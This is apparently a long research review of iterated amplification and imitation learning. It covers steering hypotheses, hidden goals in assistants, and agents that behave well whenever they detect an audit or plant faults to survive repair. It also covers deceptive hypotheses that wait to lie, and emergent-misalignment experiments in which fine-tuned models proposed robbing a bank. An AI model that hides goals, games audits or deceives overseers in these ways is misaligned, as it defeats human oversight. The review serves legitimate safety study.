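Suppose the human always recommends a new bridge if the assistant replies that the old one can't carry a 40-tonne lorry, and otherwise recommends repairs. A learner that knows this rule but has no idea what the assistant will reply gives each recommendation a probability of one half, so its average loss is one bit per question. Knowing more about the human wouldn't help. If the learner predicts the reply with 90 per cent confidence and is right nine times out of ten, its average loss falls to 0.47 bits. It can't read the reply, because the point of distillation is to answer from the question alone. The learner could ignore the assistant only if the human would write the same thing whatever the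 assistant replied.

However, the learner doesn't necessarily have to model the assistant's goals to predict its reply. If the assistant estimates loads accurately, the learner can predict the reply by estimating the load.

### When is a goal the shortest description?

Suppose the learner has to account for 50 replies. If it has no idea what the assistant is like, it may find about a thousand replies equally plausible each time, so each costs 10 bits and all 50 cost 500. If "it pursues X" takes 200 bits to state and predicts every reply, the learner saves 300 bits by modelling the goal, and would break even after 20 replies. (A neural network doesn't add up bits like this, but its capacity is limited, so it too may do better with one rule that covers many cases.)

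The 200 bits cover only the goal. The learner also has to predict what an agent with that goal would write, which may take far more machinery. But a learner that imitates people already has to reason about what they want, and it could reuse that ability for the assistant. So the models that imitate humans best may need the least extra machinery to represent an assistant's goals.

The figures below are invented, for an assistant whose replies are nearly always accurate but lean slightly towards X.

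| Description of the assistant | Bits to state it | Bits left per reply | Total for 50 replies | Total for 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 500 | 10,000 |
| It has certain habits | 80 | 3 | 230 | 3,080 |
| It answers the question accurately | 20 | 1 | 70 | 1,020 |
| It pursues X | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The description in terms of the task is the shortest from the third reply until the 180th, when the description in terms of the goal becomes equally short. After that, the one in terms of the goal is shorter because it also explains the slight leaning. Habits alone might explain the replies of a different assistant, such as one that answers every question with an apology, a numbered list and a recommendation to call an engineer.

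If the assistant hides goal X throughout training, the descriptions "it pursues X and is answering accurately for now" and "it answers accurately" both leave one bit per reply unexplained. The first therefore stays 180 bits longer in total, however many replies the learner sees, so imitation alone doesn't lead a learner to a well-hidden goal. Other evidence might, because a learner that infers authors from context may have read enough about misaligned AIs to specify the goal in far fewer than 200 bits.

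### Copied goals, steering hypotheses and persuaded teams

Whether modelling an agent's goal is harmful depends on what the learner does with the model. The most obvious danger is that it copies a misaligned assistant. Suppose the assistant wants a certain contractor to get work, so it overstates the rust on old bridges. This biases the human's answers, and the learner lowers its loss by reproducing the bias. A learner that has only picked up the habit of overstating rust may still give sound advice about tunnels, but one that has represented the assistant's goal can favour the same contractor there too, even if no training example mentioned a tunnel. Experiments have tested whether a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data that don't seem to express them.

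The assistant may instead be sound while the learner adopts a steering hypothesis about it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the behaviour of a model trained to be helpful may fit "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. A learner imitating a helpful assistant faces the same ambiguity. Both hypotheses predict the same replies until the pretending AI no longer needs to pretend. Inspecting the assistant more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because the fault is in the learner's explanation of the assistant's behaviour.

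A daemon could also arise if the learner searches internally for an algorithm to solve part of the problem. An aligned agent would try to avoid this because it would care about the consequences, but a pure predictor has no such reason. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model audit its own searches, or making it reason through many visible steps, each too small to contain a whole search. Either remedy works only if the ability to oversee such searches develops before the ability to run them unseen.

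Finally, even if the assistant and the learner are both sound, the human-AI team may be persuaded by hostile agents it has reasoned about. For example, a team might ask what distant civilisations want from us. One copy might work out that a powerful civilisation would reward obedience, another might find no flaw in the argument, and the human at the top might follow the advice. The learner would then imitate a team that had reached the same conclusion as Matolcsi's oracle, and more accurate imitation would make the result worse. Trusting only sources with a good record wouldn't protect the team, because an agent waiting to betray it would also have a good record.

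### Yudkowsky's challenges

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of amplification, and Christiano replied to it point by point. Yudkowsky began by claiming that a system made of aligned parts needn't be aligned. He called the scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding any Chinese. Moral people could likewise operate the parts of a computer, and if none of them understood the program, their morality would have no effect on what it did.

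His example was a team of people who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. If they succeeded by passing around symbols that none of them understood, none of them could tell whether the team was using the method for good or evil.

Christiano agreed that combining aligned parts does not guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so the aim is to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He accepted that if a team of aligned people ran a dangerous search, they would be "back to square one". The main point in dispute was whether people can split difficult thinking into pieces they understand. He hoped to test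 this on simple tasks where the two men expected different results.

They also disagreed about where improvement would come from. Christiano had compared the scheme to AlphaGo, a Go program that searches ahead for good moves, trains a network to suggest such moves directly, and then searches again with the improved network. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go determine who won, which keeps the process aimed at winning. He argued that a network that improves its moves using only its own evaluations could stop improving, because nothing outside it would correct its mistakes. Christiano granted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

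### How exact must the imitation be?

Yudkowsky found the idea of imitating a human exactly the most promising. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as varying the electrical activity in the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Training on the visible result leaves room for hidden behavior like this, whereas an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties.

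He thought this protection might vanish quickly with small errors. An imitation slightly less intelligent than Christiano but otherwise exactly like him would probably still be safe, but one that people merely couldn't tell from Christiano could contain anything they were unable to detect. He also argued that imitating someone can be harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to reproduce the style of Shuusaku, a historical Go master, well enough to fool a scholar than to build a program that beats him. The scheme might therefore need a dangerously powerful learner before its first round, and the learner would later have to imitate whole teams.

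Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation. His plan didn't depend on it, but did require that somebody be able to recognise the errors that matter. He wanted a smarter overseer, itself built by amplification, to look inside the learner and recognise harmful side effects, and he wanted separate methods for finding situations in which the learner would behave badly. An imitation that avoided dangerous optimisation could make many mistakes and still be safe, though it might be too incompetent to be useful.

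Log loss detects those errors poorly. Hubinger and colleagues note that it rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever humans write, without ensuring that humans would write what the model produces. If a learner assigns 1 per cent of its probability to answers no human would give, and is otherwise perfect, its loss rises by only 0.0145 bits per answer, but it would produce such an answer about once in every hundred.

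Yudkowsky applied similar arithmetic to removing dishonest predictors. As he recalled the scheme, Christiano would train a million varied predictors, hoping that at least one was honest, and consult a real person when they disagreed. Yudkowsky imagined a team that sends a quadrillion messages, where an attacker could succeed by corrupting any one of a billion of them. A dishonest predictor could then give its chosen messages some chance of appearing while taking only 0.0001 per cent of the probability away from true ones. After a million tests against reality, its odds relative to an honest predictor would fall by a factor of only about 2.7. Making them a thousand times worse would take seven million tests, or about 19,000 years of human work, since each test uses a person thinking for a day.

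Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a constant number of tests for each bad predictor. He had also become pessimistic about using a large collection of predictors, and more hopeful about verifying models and making their workings visible. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal to the plan.

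In later discussion, a defender of the scheme argued that nobody has to align a very powerful system all at once, because each new system is only slightly smarter than the smartest one already aligned. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would think this didn't help with the first step, because a learner that could imitate even a fairly dull human might already be powerful enough to contain dangerous optimisers. Christiano thought the difficulties were legitimate, but that many of them would affect other approaches to alignment too. Yudkowsky still didn't believe the scheme would work, though he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

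### Following one error through ten rounds

Later rounds can hide a mistake made in an earlier one. Suppose the first assistant fails to account for sea air making bridges rust faster. It tells the human that a coastal bridge can carry 30 tonnes, when the true figure is 20, and the second model learns to give 30 tonnes directly. In the next round, the human asks the second model what it would cost to keep the bridge open, and gets an estimate that leaves out the extra strengthening the bridge needs. The third model learns to give low maintenance estimates for coastal bridges. By then no answer mentions rust or 30 tonnes, so a human who checks the advice sees only a cost that looks reasonable. An engineer could still find the error by asking separately about the load and the condition of the girders.

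If each round independently has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a lasting fault, the chance of at least one in ten rounds is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

and for a hundred rounds it is 63 per cent. The calculation assumes that a round is equally likely to go wrong whatever happened in the others. That may be too pessimistic if every fault would come from the same blind spot in the same human, since the rounds would then tend to succeed or fail together. It also assumes that later rounds never repair a fault. If each round had an even chance of correcting whatever it inherited, the chance of a fault remaining after the tenth would be only about 2 per cent.

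A deliberate agent would violate both assumptions. It could recognise attempts at repair and give the answers most likely to survive them. Once it influenced the third model, it would be helping the human who supervised the fourth. It could then also make the next fault more likely, or plant a second one in case people found the first.

It would also make inspection less informative. Suppose an audit after round ten catches ordinary faults 90 per cent of the time and finds nothing. The probability of an ordinary fault falls from 9.6 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if the fault is an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises an audit, the probability stays at 9.6 per cent.

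### Could the deliberation police itself?

In 2019 Christiano considered the danger that selection among ideas would produce harmful agents within an enormous HCH tree, even if every human in it was well-meaning. If 10^100 humans pass messages to one another, the messages that survive may be those that are good at getting people to pass them on. He thought this selection could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans, and strong enough to produce something that pursued its goals through people who didn't understand what they were doing.

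His proposed defence depends on universality. A question-answering system is universal with respect to a class of programs if we would trust its beliefs over theirs, even after learning what those programs believe. Programs may conceal their beliefs, so the full definition also covers beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to a program by examining its code and memory. Christiano thought the safety of amplification largely depended on whether HCH has this property.

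A universal HCH would also help with steering hypotheses. A malicious model must represent its own goal, so HCH would have that information too and could reject the model. HCH could instead supply the learner's prior, much as in Christiano's proposal to learn the prior from human judgement. If HCH has all the information the malicious model has, the model would have no advantage in prediction.

To protect HCH from attacks built out of its own reasoning, Christiano defined two procedures that call each other. "Filtered HCH" answers questions as HCH does, but passes each piece of work to a filter before releasing the answer. The filter asks filtered HCH for the best argument that the work is harmful, then asks it to judge the work given that argument. The filter does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the work, filtered HCH returns a symbol that means "no answer".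 Such an attack has to rely on some reason why it would succeed. If filtered HCH has all the knowledge used in the attack, it knows that reason and can recognise the attack.

Each check takes more computation than the work it examines, and so has more chances to go wrong. Suppose a piece of work turns malicious one time in a million, and a check takes 100 times as much computation. Each check then fails about one time in 10,000. If three checks fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about three in 100 million, roughly 33 times lower than the original risk. But if each check took 1,000 times as much computation as the work, that chance would be about three in a million, three times the original risk.

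Independence matters here, as it did across rounds, because a particular question or a sufficiently persuasive message might deceive all three checks for the same reason. The majority vote would then give no protection. Christiano hoped that in such cases only a small part of the work could be malicious, so that a version of filtered HCH too small to contain the attack could detect it. A reader who summarised the post found this part hard to follow and wanted a concrete example of how an attack could arise among humans who see only inputs known to be safe.

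Evan Hubinger raised the separate concern that training might condense a harmful search into a network's weights, so that the final model works like a table of stored answers. An overseer could then know everything in the table without knowing that a search for ways to deceive people had produced it. To detect this, the overseer would need all the information in the entire training process, including any earlier rounds.

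Long chains of messages may settle into patterns even without a hostile agent. One writer on HCH suggested that a person who receives very sad text might tend to write very sad text, and that patterns like this return after small deviations. The most durable ones would look like exaggerated ordinary human nature. The risk is greater because the same person fills every position in the tree and might approach a philosophical question in the same unproductive frame of mind at every level.

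A commenter replied that if humans can solve alignment, a reliable imitation of humans working for long enough should solve it too, and that if such work is bound to go wrong, so is our own research. The tree could contain a whole research community instead of one person. But the commenter would not have the learner imitate the whole world, because a hostile AI would probably get into the imitation. The commenter later came to think that such leakage was a bigger problem than it had first seemed.

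### Predicting a process that includes your own predictions

After the first few rounds, much of the training data depends on earlier versions of the learner. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the AI author the learner predicts may therefore be the learner itself. It can then predict what the whole training process will eventually produce and output that immediately.

Predicting the final result of amplification early should be no worse than running the process, as long as the learner predicts nothing else, because the developers were going to get that result anyway. It might also save training time. But the learner could predict something else, and Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a future malign superintelligence that pretends to be taking part in amplification. If one model in the series starts predicting that, every other model that predicts the outcome of the series has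 to take it into account. A fault expected in round ten can therefore influence round one, which the 9.6 per cent calculation doesn't allow for.

Early predictions may also change the outcome. Let x be the probability that the current model recommends replacing the bridge. Suppose the human follows the assistant half the time and otherwise works alone, recommending replacement in 60 per cent of those cases. The next model, if it imitates perfectly, recommends replacement with a probability of

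next x = 0.3 + 0.5x

Whatever the first model recommends, later ones approach 60 per cent. If the first probability is 100 per cent, the next are 80, 70, 65 and so on. 60 per cent is the only fixed point, meaning the only value that reproduces itself. But if the human always follows the assistant, next x = x, and every value is a fixed point. The process then recommends whatever the model predicts it will, whether replacement or repairs.

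A scene in Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* shows how somebody can overlook a fixed point. Harry wants to find the two prime factors of 181,429 by receiving a note from his future self. If the numbers on the note multiply to 181,429, he will copy them and send them back in time. If they don't, he will change them first. He therefore expects the only consistent note to be the one with the correct factors. The note he receives reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME", in shaky handwriting. He is so alarmed that he copies it and sends it back, which makes that note consistent too.

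In theory, careful humans could rule out such surprises by making every sub-question strictly simpler than the question it came from. The chain would then end in questions that a human answers alone, and there would be only one fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can always do this, and any real process stops at a finite depth. Where several outcomes are possible, the early models' predictions determine which one occurs. If those predictions favour outcomes that make the world easier to predict, the result could be very unsafe. For example, they could favour an outcome in which people accept whatever the assistant recommends, because such people are easy to predict.

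Developers could reduce the dependence by adding answers from people working alone. In the bridge example, suppose one answer in ten comes from an unaided human and the rest follow the assistant. The only fixed point is again 60 per cent, but a series that starts at 100 per cent is still at about 74 per cent after ten rounds. A larger share of unaided answers would move the series towards 60 per cent faster, but those answers take human time, and amplification was supposed to improve on them for the hardest questions.

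## Can an imitator defer to humans when its hypotheses disagree?

Steering hypotheses make the same predictions as honest ones until they give a deliberately false one, so a learner could act alone while its hypotheses agree and ask a person when they don't. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this and proves limits on the harm it can cause. The imitator learns to copy a person, called the demonstrator, in a world that never restarts. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the world does restart, for example that a driving program gets a new car after every crash. In this paper, training never ends, and the imitator makes more of the choices itself as it learns.

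### Acting on the lowest probability

Each hypothesis gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. Only the demonstrator's choices change the hypotheses' weights, because the imitator's own actions are no evidence about the demonstrator. At each step, the imitator does three things:

1. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the heavier ones. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
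2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to it.
3. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an engineer decides every morning whether to close a bridge. The honest hypothesis describes the engineer correctly, but a steering hypothesis that would push the imitator to close the bridge today has 32 times as much weight.

| | Leave open | Close | Ask |
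|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis | 90% | 10% | |
| Steering hypothesis | 20% | 80% | |
| Imitator | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Result, including the engineer's answers | 83% | 17% | |

A weighted average of the two hypotheses would close the bridge 78 per cent of the time. The imitator closes it only 17 per cent of the time, including the days when the engineer makes the decision. If the engineer answers a query by leaving the bridge open, the steering hypothesis's lead falls from 32:1 to about 7:1, and three such answers would put the honest hypothesis ahead.

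This works only if α is small enough. The honest hypothesis has 1/33 of the weight, or about 3 per cent, so the imitator keeps it if α is 0.01. If α were 0.1, the imitator would drop the honest hypothesis, close the bridge 80 per cent of the time and never ask the engineer. Even with α at 0.01, the engineer might by chance answer the first query by closing the bridge, which would raise the steering hypothesis's lead to 256 and push the honest hypothesis below the threshold.

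### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the true hypothesis about the demonstrator. The probability that the imitator keeps this hypothesis at every step is at least

1 − α/w

In the bridge example, the chance of ever losing the honest hypothesis is at most 33 per cent when α is 0.01. Reducing α to 0.0001 lowers that limit to 0.33 per cent.

The cost of a small α is more queries. If k is the number of possible actions and θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then

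expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = k × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, but the theorem doesn't cap the total number of queries. If θ were one over the square root of the step number, its cubes would have a finite sum but the queries would go on for ever.

If α is below w and the imitator always keeps the true hypothesis, its action probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's. The expected sum of the cubed differences is at most s/(1 − α/w).

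The main theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator made every choice. Let b be the probability of such an event within the first t steps, and let X = t²s/(27b). The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while it keeps the true hypothesis throughout, is at most

t²s / (ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³

This limit approaches zero as b does, but slowly, because b appears only inside logarithms. It also leaves out the cases where the imitator loses the true hypothesis, which can raise the probability of a disaster by as much as α/w.

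The proof relies on the fact that, while the true hypothesis is in the kept set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Queries can then raise an action's total probability by a factor of at most 1 + θ. In the bridge example, the probability of closing rises from 10 to 17 per cent, a factor of exactly 1.7. If the probability of asking were 1 per cent at each of 100 steps, no sequence of events would be more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the demonstrator.

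The general formula is much weaker. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, s is about 500 billion. Over 1,000 steps, the formula then gives a limit below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about 10^-345,000. For a run this short, a tighter limit comes from the fact that 1 + θ is never more than 2, so 1,000 steps can multiply a probability by at most 2^1000, or about 10^301. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether a better proof would improve it.

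Their toy example performed far better than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about the agent and an α of 10^-14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the travel agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left over bad recommendations. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities in this case is about 2 × 10^50. But none of the hypotheses contained agents choosing when to lie, so the example doesn't test the case that matters most here.

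### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems require the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses and α to be below its weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude lower, but they offer no general way to estimate that weight. For the results about events, they also assume what they call fairness, meaning that the demonstrator and the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The theorems don't cover hypotheses that do harm through the physical side effects of computing them.

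They accept that no model of a person will be exactly right. But a hypothesis that is right only about the important decisions may not be enough. Kosoy explained in her interview with AXRP that a predictor with a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but none about the odd ones may not learn to predict the even ones either. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every even bit perfectly but gives each odd bit that arrives a probability of only 1/10. A rival that treats every bit as a coin toss gives each pair of bits a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/10 for the first hypothesis, and soon outweighs it. Similarly, an imitator might drop a hypothesis that is right about when the engineer closes bridges because it is wrong about how the engineer words the notices.

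### When the true hypothesis is 30 bits behind

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result, Christiano objected that the imitator might have to ask far too often. He imagined N hypotheses of equal weight, only one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false hypotheses give the same catastrophic action, and only the true one disagrees. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees while the rest give the right action. The imitator can't tell whether the one that disagrees is the true hypothesis, so it has to ask all N times.

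The number of queries can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, while the general error bound for a weighted average grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the minus 100 trillion for a model of a real person.

Cohen accepted the example but thought early learning would be much faster. Most rival hypotheses would be wrong about ordinary behaviour, so each observation might eliminate half of them. Only hypotheses able to predict correctly would survive this stage. After that, the number of queries would depend on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true one's. He thought a number of queries proportional to that ratio was acceptable.

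Suppose the steering hypotheses are 30 bits ahead at that point, or about a billion to one. Then α must be below about one in a billion, or the imitator may drop the true hypothesis immediately. To keep the chance of losing it later to 1 per cent, α must be about 10^-11. With two actions, s is then about 5 × 10^43. That figure comes from a loose proof, but in Christiano's example, a billion steering hypotheses, each with as much weight as the true one, would still require about a billion queries. Answering one a minute nonstop would take about 1,900 years.

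Setting α higher to save time could be disastrous. A commenter considered 10 billion equally weighted hypotheses with an α of one in 10,000. The imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, so the true one has about a one in a million chance of being included. If all the others predict an action that kills the demonstrator, the imitator takes that action without asking. Its later queries go unanswered, and it learns to imitate a demonstrator who does nothing.

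Christiano thought that 30 bits might be optimistic. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, he wouldn't be surprised to find that the intended model needed 100 more bits than a treacherous one that predicted just as well. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model would be shorter, because a treacherous one has to contain a way of working out the truth. Christiano replied that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a whole program can be shorter than one of its parts written out separately.

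They also disagreed about how many lies there would be. Cohen pointed out that it takes only one query to stop a single steering hypothesis, however much more weight it has than the true one. Many hypotheses might also choose the same few important moments, so that one answer would eliminate them all. Christiano answered that if a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding bits to it, for example to set the date of the lie, can produce about 2^100 variants with at least as much weight as the true program. The human's workload therefore depends on how many separate occasions the lies fall on, which the total weight of the steering hypotheses doesn't determine.

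The steering hypotheses would benefit as a group if they spread out their lies and exhausted the human, but Cohen thought no single hypothesis had a reason to lie early. One that did would trigger a query and lose its weight, while any benefit would go to those that waited. Hubinger suggested that deceptive hypotheses might coordinate anyway, and another commenter thought some might prefer a rival's success to having people shut the system down. Cohen replied that a world run by a random rival would probably contain almost nothing they valued. He also measured the burden on the human by the proportion of steps that needed a query, so he could accept a large number of queries if they were spread over a long enough time.

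Christiano considered a case where people would answer only a billion queries but there were two billion competent steering hypotheses. On at least some of the two billion best occasions for a lie, the chance of a query would be at most one half, so some hypothesis could profit by lying then. Cohen objected that the imitator asks whenever a hypothesis it takes seriously disagrees with the others, rather than rationing its queries in advance, so a lie always triggers a query as long as the true hypothesis remains in the set. This answers Christiano's argument if people keep answering queries. If they lose patience and raise α to get fewer queries, the steering hypotheses that waited get a chance to lie without triggering one.

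### Kosoy's confidence thresholds

Kosoy had developed similar methods, which she called confidence thresholds. In the same discussion, she sketched a version for predicting a person who answers every question with 0 or 1 and always gives the same answer to the same question. The designers have to supply a lower limit, δ, on the weight of the true hypothesis and an upper limit, ε, on the total weight of all malign hypotheses. The predictor starts by discarding every hypothesis with weight below δ, and later discards any that makes a wrong prediction.

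Let p0 and p1 be the total starting weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The predictor outputs 0 if p0 is greater than p1 + ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 1. It outputs 1 under the same rule with 0 and 1 swapped, and otherwise it asks. Suppose ε is 0.05 and p1 is 0.30. If p0 is 0.40, the predictor outputs 0, because removing the malign hypotheses couldn't put 1 ahead. If p0 is 0.33, it asks.

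At first, the two sides have nearly equal weight whenever the imitator asks, so each answer removes about half the remaining weight. After about log2(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is comparable with ε. Each later answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, so about ε/δ more queries are enough. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a person whose answers never vary. If the answers vary, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, because steering hypotheses could shift the probabilities slightly many times.

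| Largest possible lead of the malign hypotheses, ε/δ | Queries if answers never vary | Queries if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | about a million |
| 30 bits | about a billion | about 10^18 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | about 10^60 |

Kosoy at first argued that ε/δ shouldn't be large. She reasoned that a simulation hypothesis would be far ahead only if it explained our laws of physics much better than the ordinary hypothesis, and in that case we probably would be in a simulation. She withdrew this argument during the discussion, agreeing with Christiano that such a hypothesis could instead gain its lead by saving bits on the bridge rules. If that lead is astronomical, no practical number of queries is enough.

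Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that it chose the laws of physics by simplicity but chose the bridge rules at random from simple machines with many possible states. The honest hypothesis could then have complicated bridge rules without losing so much weight. Christiano found this kind of repair "scary", because an attacker could exploit anything the designers had overlooked. Kosoy answered that many mistakes in a prior would favour attackers from universes that shared the same bias, who would then target universes like their own rather than ours. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she also considers an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses, but thinks it might be very difficult to construct.

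In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed predicting HCH with expert advice, a method that averages the forecasts of a fixed list of predictors, called experts, and gives more weight to those that have done well. Like the general error bound, its guarantee limits only the total loss, so a group of dishonest experts could still cause one very harmful error. The imitator and Kosoy's predictor are meant to prevent that error by asking a human, but the number of queries may grow with the dishonest experts' lead instead of its logarithm.

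### From a list of hypotheses to a neural network

Both methods need a list of weighted hypotheses, but training usually produces a single neural network. Christiano expected efficient learners to run one hypothesis most of the time, so running every serious rival could multiply the computation needed by about ε/δ. Kosoy suggested training a varied population of networks from different random starting points and checking how well they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake without triggering a query. Cohen claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

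Asking a human isn't always safe either, because a system that controls something urgent may do harm by waiting for an answer. Christiano also worried that every trustworthy system might stop at the same moment.

### When the demonstrator uses an AI assistant

The theorems compare the imitator with its demonstrator, whoever that is. Suppose the engineer now consults a misaligned assistant and closes the bridge on 60 per cent of days instead of 10. If all the kept hypotheses predict this, the imitator also closes it on 60 per cent of days and never defers. If they disagree, it defers to the engineer, who consults the same assistant before answering. The answer adds weight to the hypotheses that best predict the assistant's influence, so deferring more often only makes the imitator reproduce that influence more accurately.

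A comment on *formal inner alignment prospectus* describes the same difficulty using an agent called Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate people through a model's predictions of him. Even if querying humans corrects the model's wrong predictions, a correct prediction of Dr Nefarious would still be unsafe to follow.

The assistant could also break the fairness condition. It might behave well for the first thousand queries and then start manipulating the engineer, because later queries would be rare and have more effect. The engineer's choices would then depend on the record of who made earlier decisions, and the theorem about unlikely events would no longer apply.

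Amplification also makes it harder to include the true demonstrator among the hypotheses. Cohen and his co-authors observed that an imitator of a person can be bigger than the person it models. But in amplification the demonstrator is a person together with the previous imitator, so each new imitator may have to be bigger than the last. Kosoy notes that distillation can fail because the system being imitated is too complex, and that using more computing power to avoid this may be no better than running the original imitation faster.

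Repeated rounds also weaken the guarantee. Cohen thought the bounds could be chained together but would grow. If each of ten rounds has up to a 1 per cent chance of losing the true hypothesis, the total chance may be as high as 10 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, developers would have to make α ten times smaller in every round, which would multiply the limit s by 1,000. Christiano also thought that for an HCH tree of N people, the imitator might be allowed to raise the probability of a catastrophe by only about one part in N, which would take at least about N queries.

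Kosoy thought that if people could divide the work among many short imitations run in parallel, instead of one long one, this would keep hostile AIs from leaking into the imitation. Developers could also have the engineer answer queries without the assistant, but the imitator would then lose whatever a good assistant would have added.

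## What do experiments on language models show?

An assistant's faults may pass to a learner, depending on what the learner picks up from AI-written text. Researchers can test this on language models, and their experiments concern AI authors and characters that a model learns about from text. None of the studies below tests for a steering hypothesis, so even bad behaviour in all of them would not be evidence for Christiano's simulated civilisations.

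### From bad code to a bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

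Researchers tested the models on 44 prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Models fine-tuned on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect isn't just the loss of that training.

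In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received only a score, which was higher for inaccurate answers. It still became broadly misaligned, so copying a misaligned author can't be the whole explanation. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, the researchers suspected that the training had drawn on something already in the model.

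To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and from those the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or fiction.

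This suggests an explanation that involves no agent with plans. A villain or a joker is more likely than a careful adviser to give each of the 6,000 wrong answers, so strengthening one existing feature lowers the loss on all of them. That feature also affects answers about money and politics. When given the 44 prompts, these models proposed bank robbery, whereas an agent hiding a goal would have answered politely.

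The result suggests that a learner that imitates AI-assisted answers may pick up a broad trait from a narrow error. If an assistant overstates the rust on bridges, for example, the trait the learner picks up may also affect its advice on tunnels. The error would have to be fairly common. In mixed data, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code answers were wrong. The toxic feature became more active at 5 per cent, when answers to the 44 prompts still showed no misalignment. The misalignment was also easy to reverse, at least by this test. After 35 training steps on secure code, the misalignment score of a model that had learned from insecure code fell to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

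### Where the villain comes from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

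*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. This addresses the objection that features found in a model after such fine-tuning may only describe the effects of that training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

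Fine-tuning might damage the mechanism that keeps a model's characters apart, rather than just change which character the assistant plays, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes. To test this, the paper suggests training a model on harmful data while preserving the answers it gives when asked to play various people. If the assistant still became harmful, a change of character would be enough to explain the effect. Some kind of damage seems common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that coherence fell in all eight models it examined, and that deception rose in all eight from rates that were already between 46 and 70 per cent.

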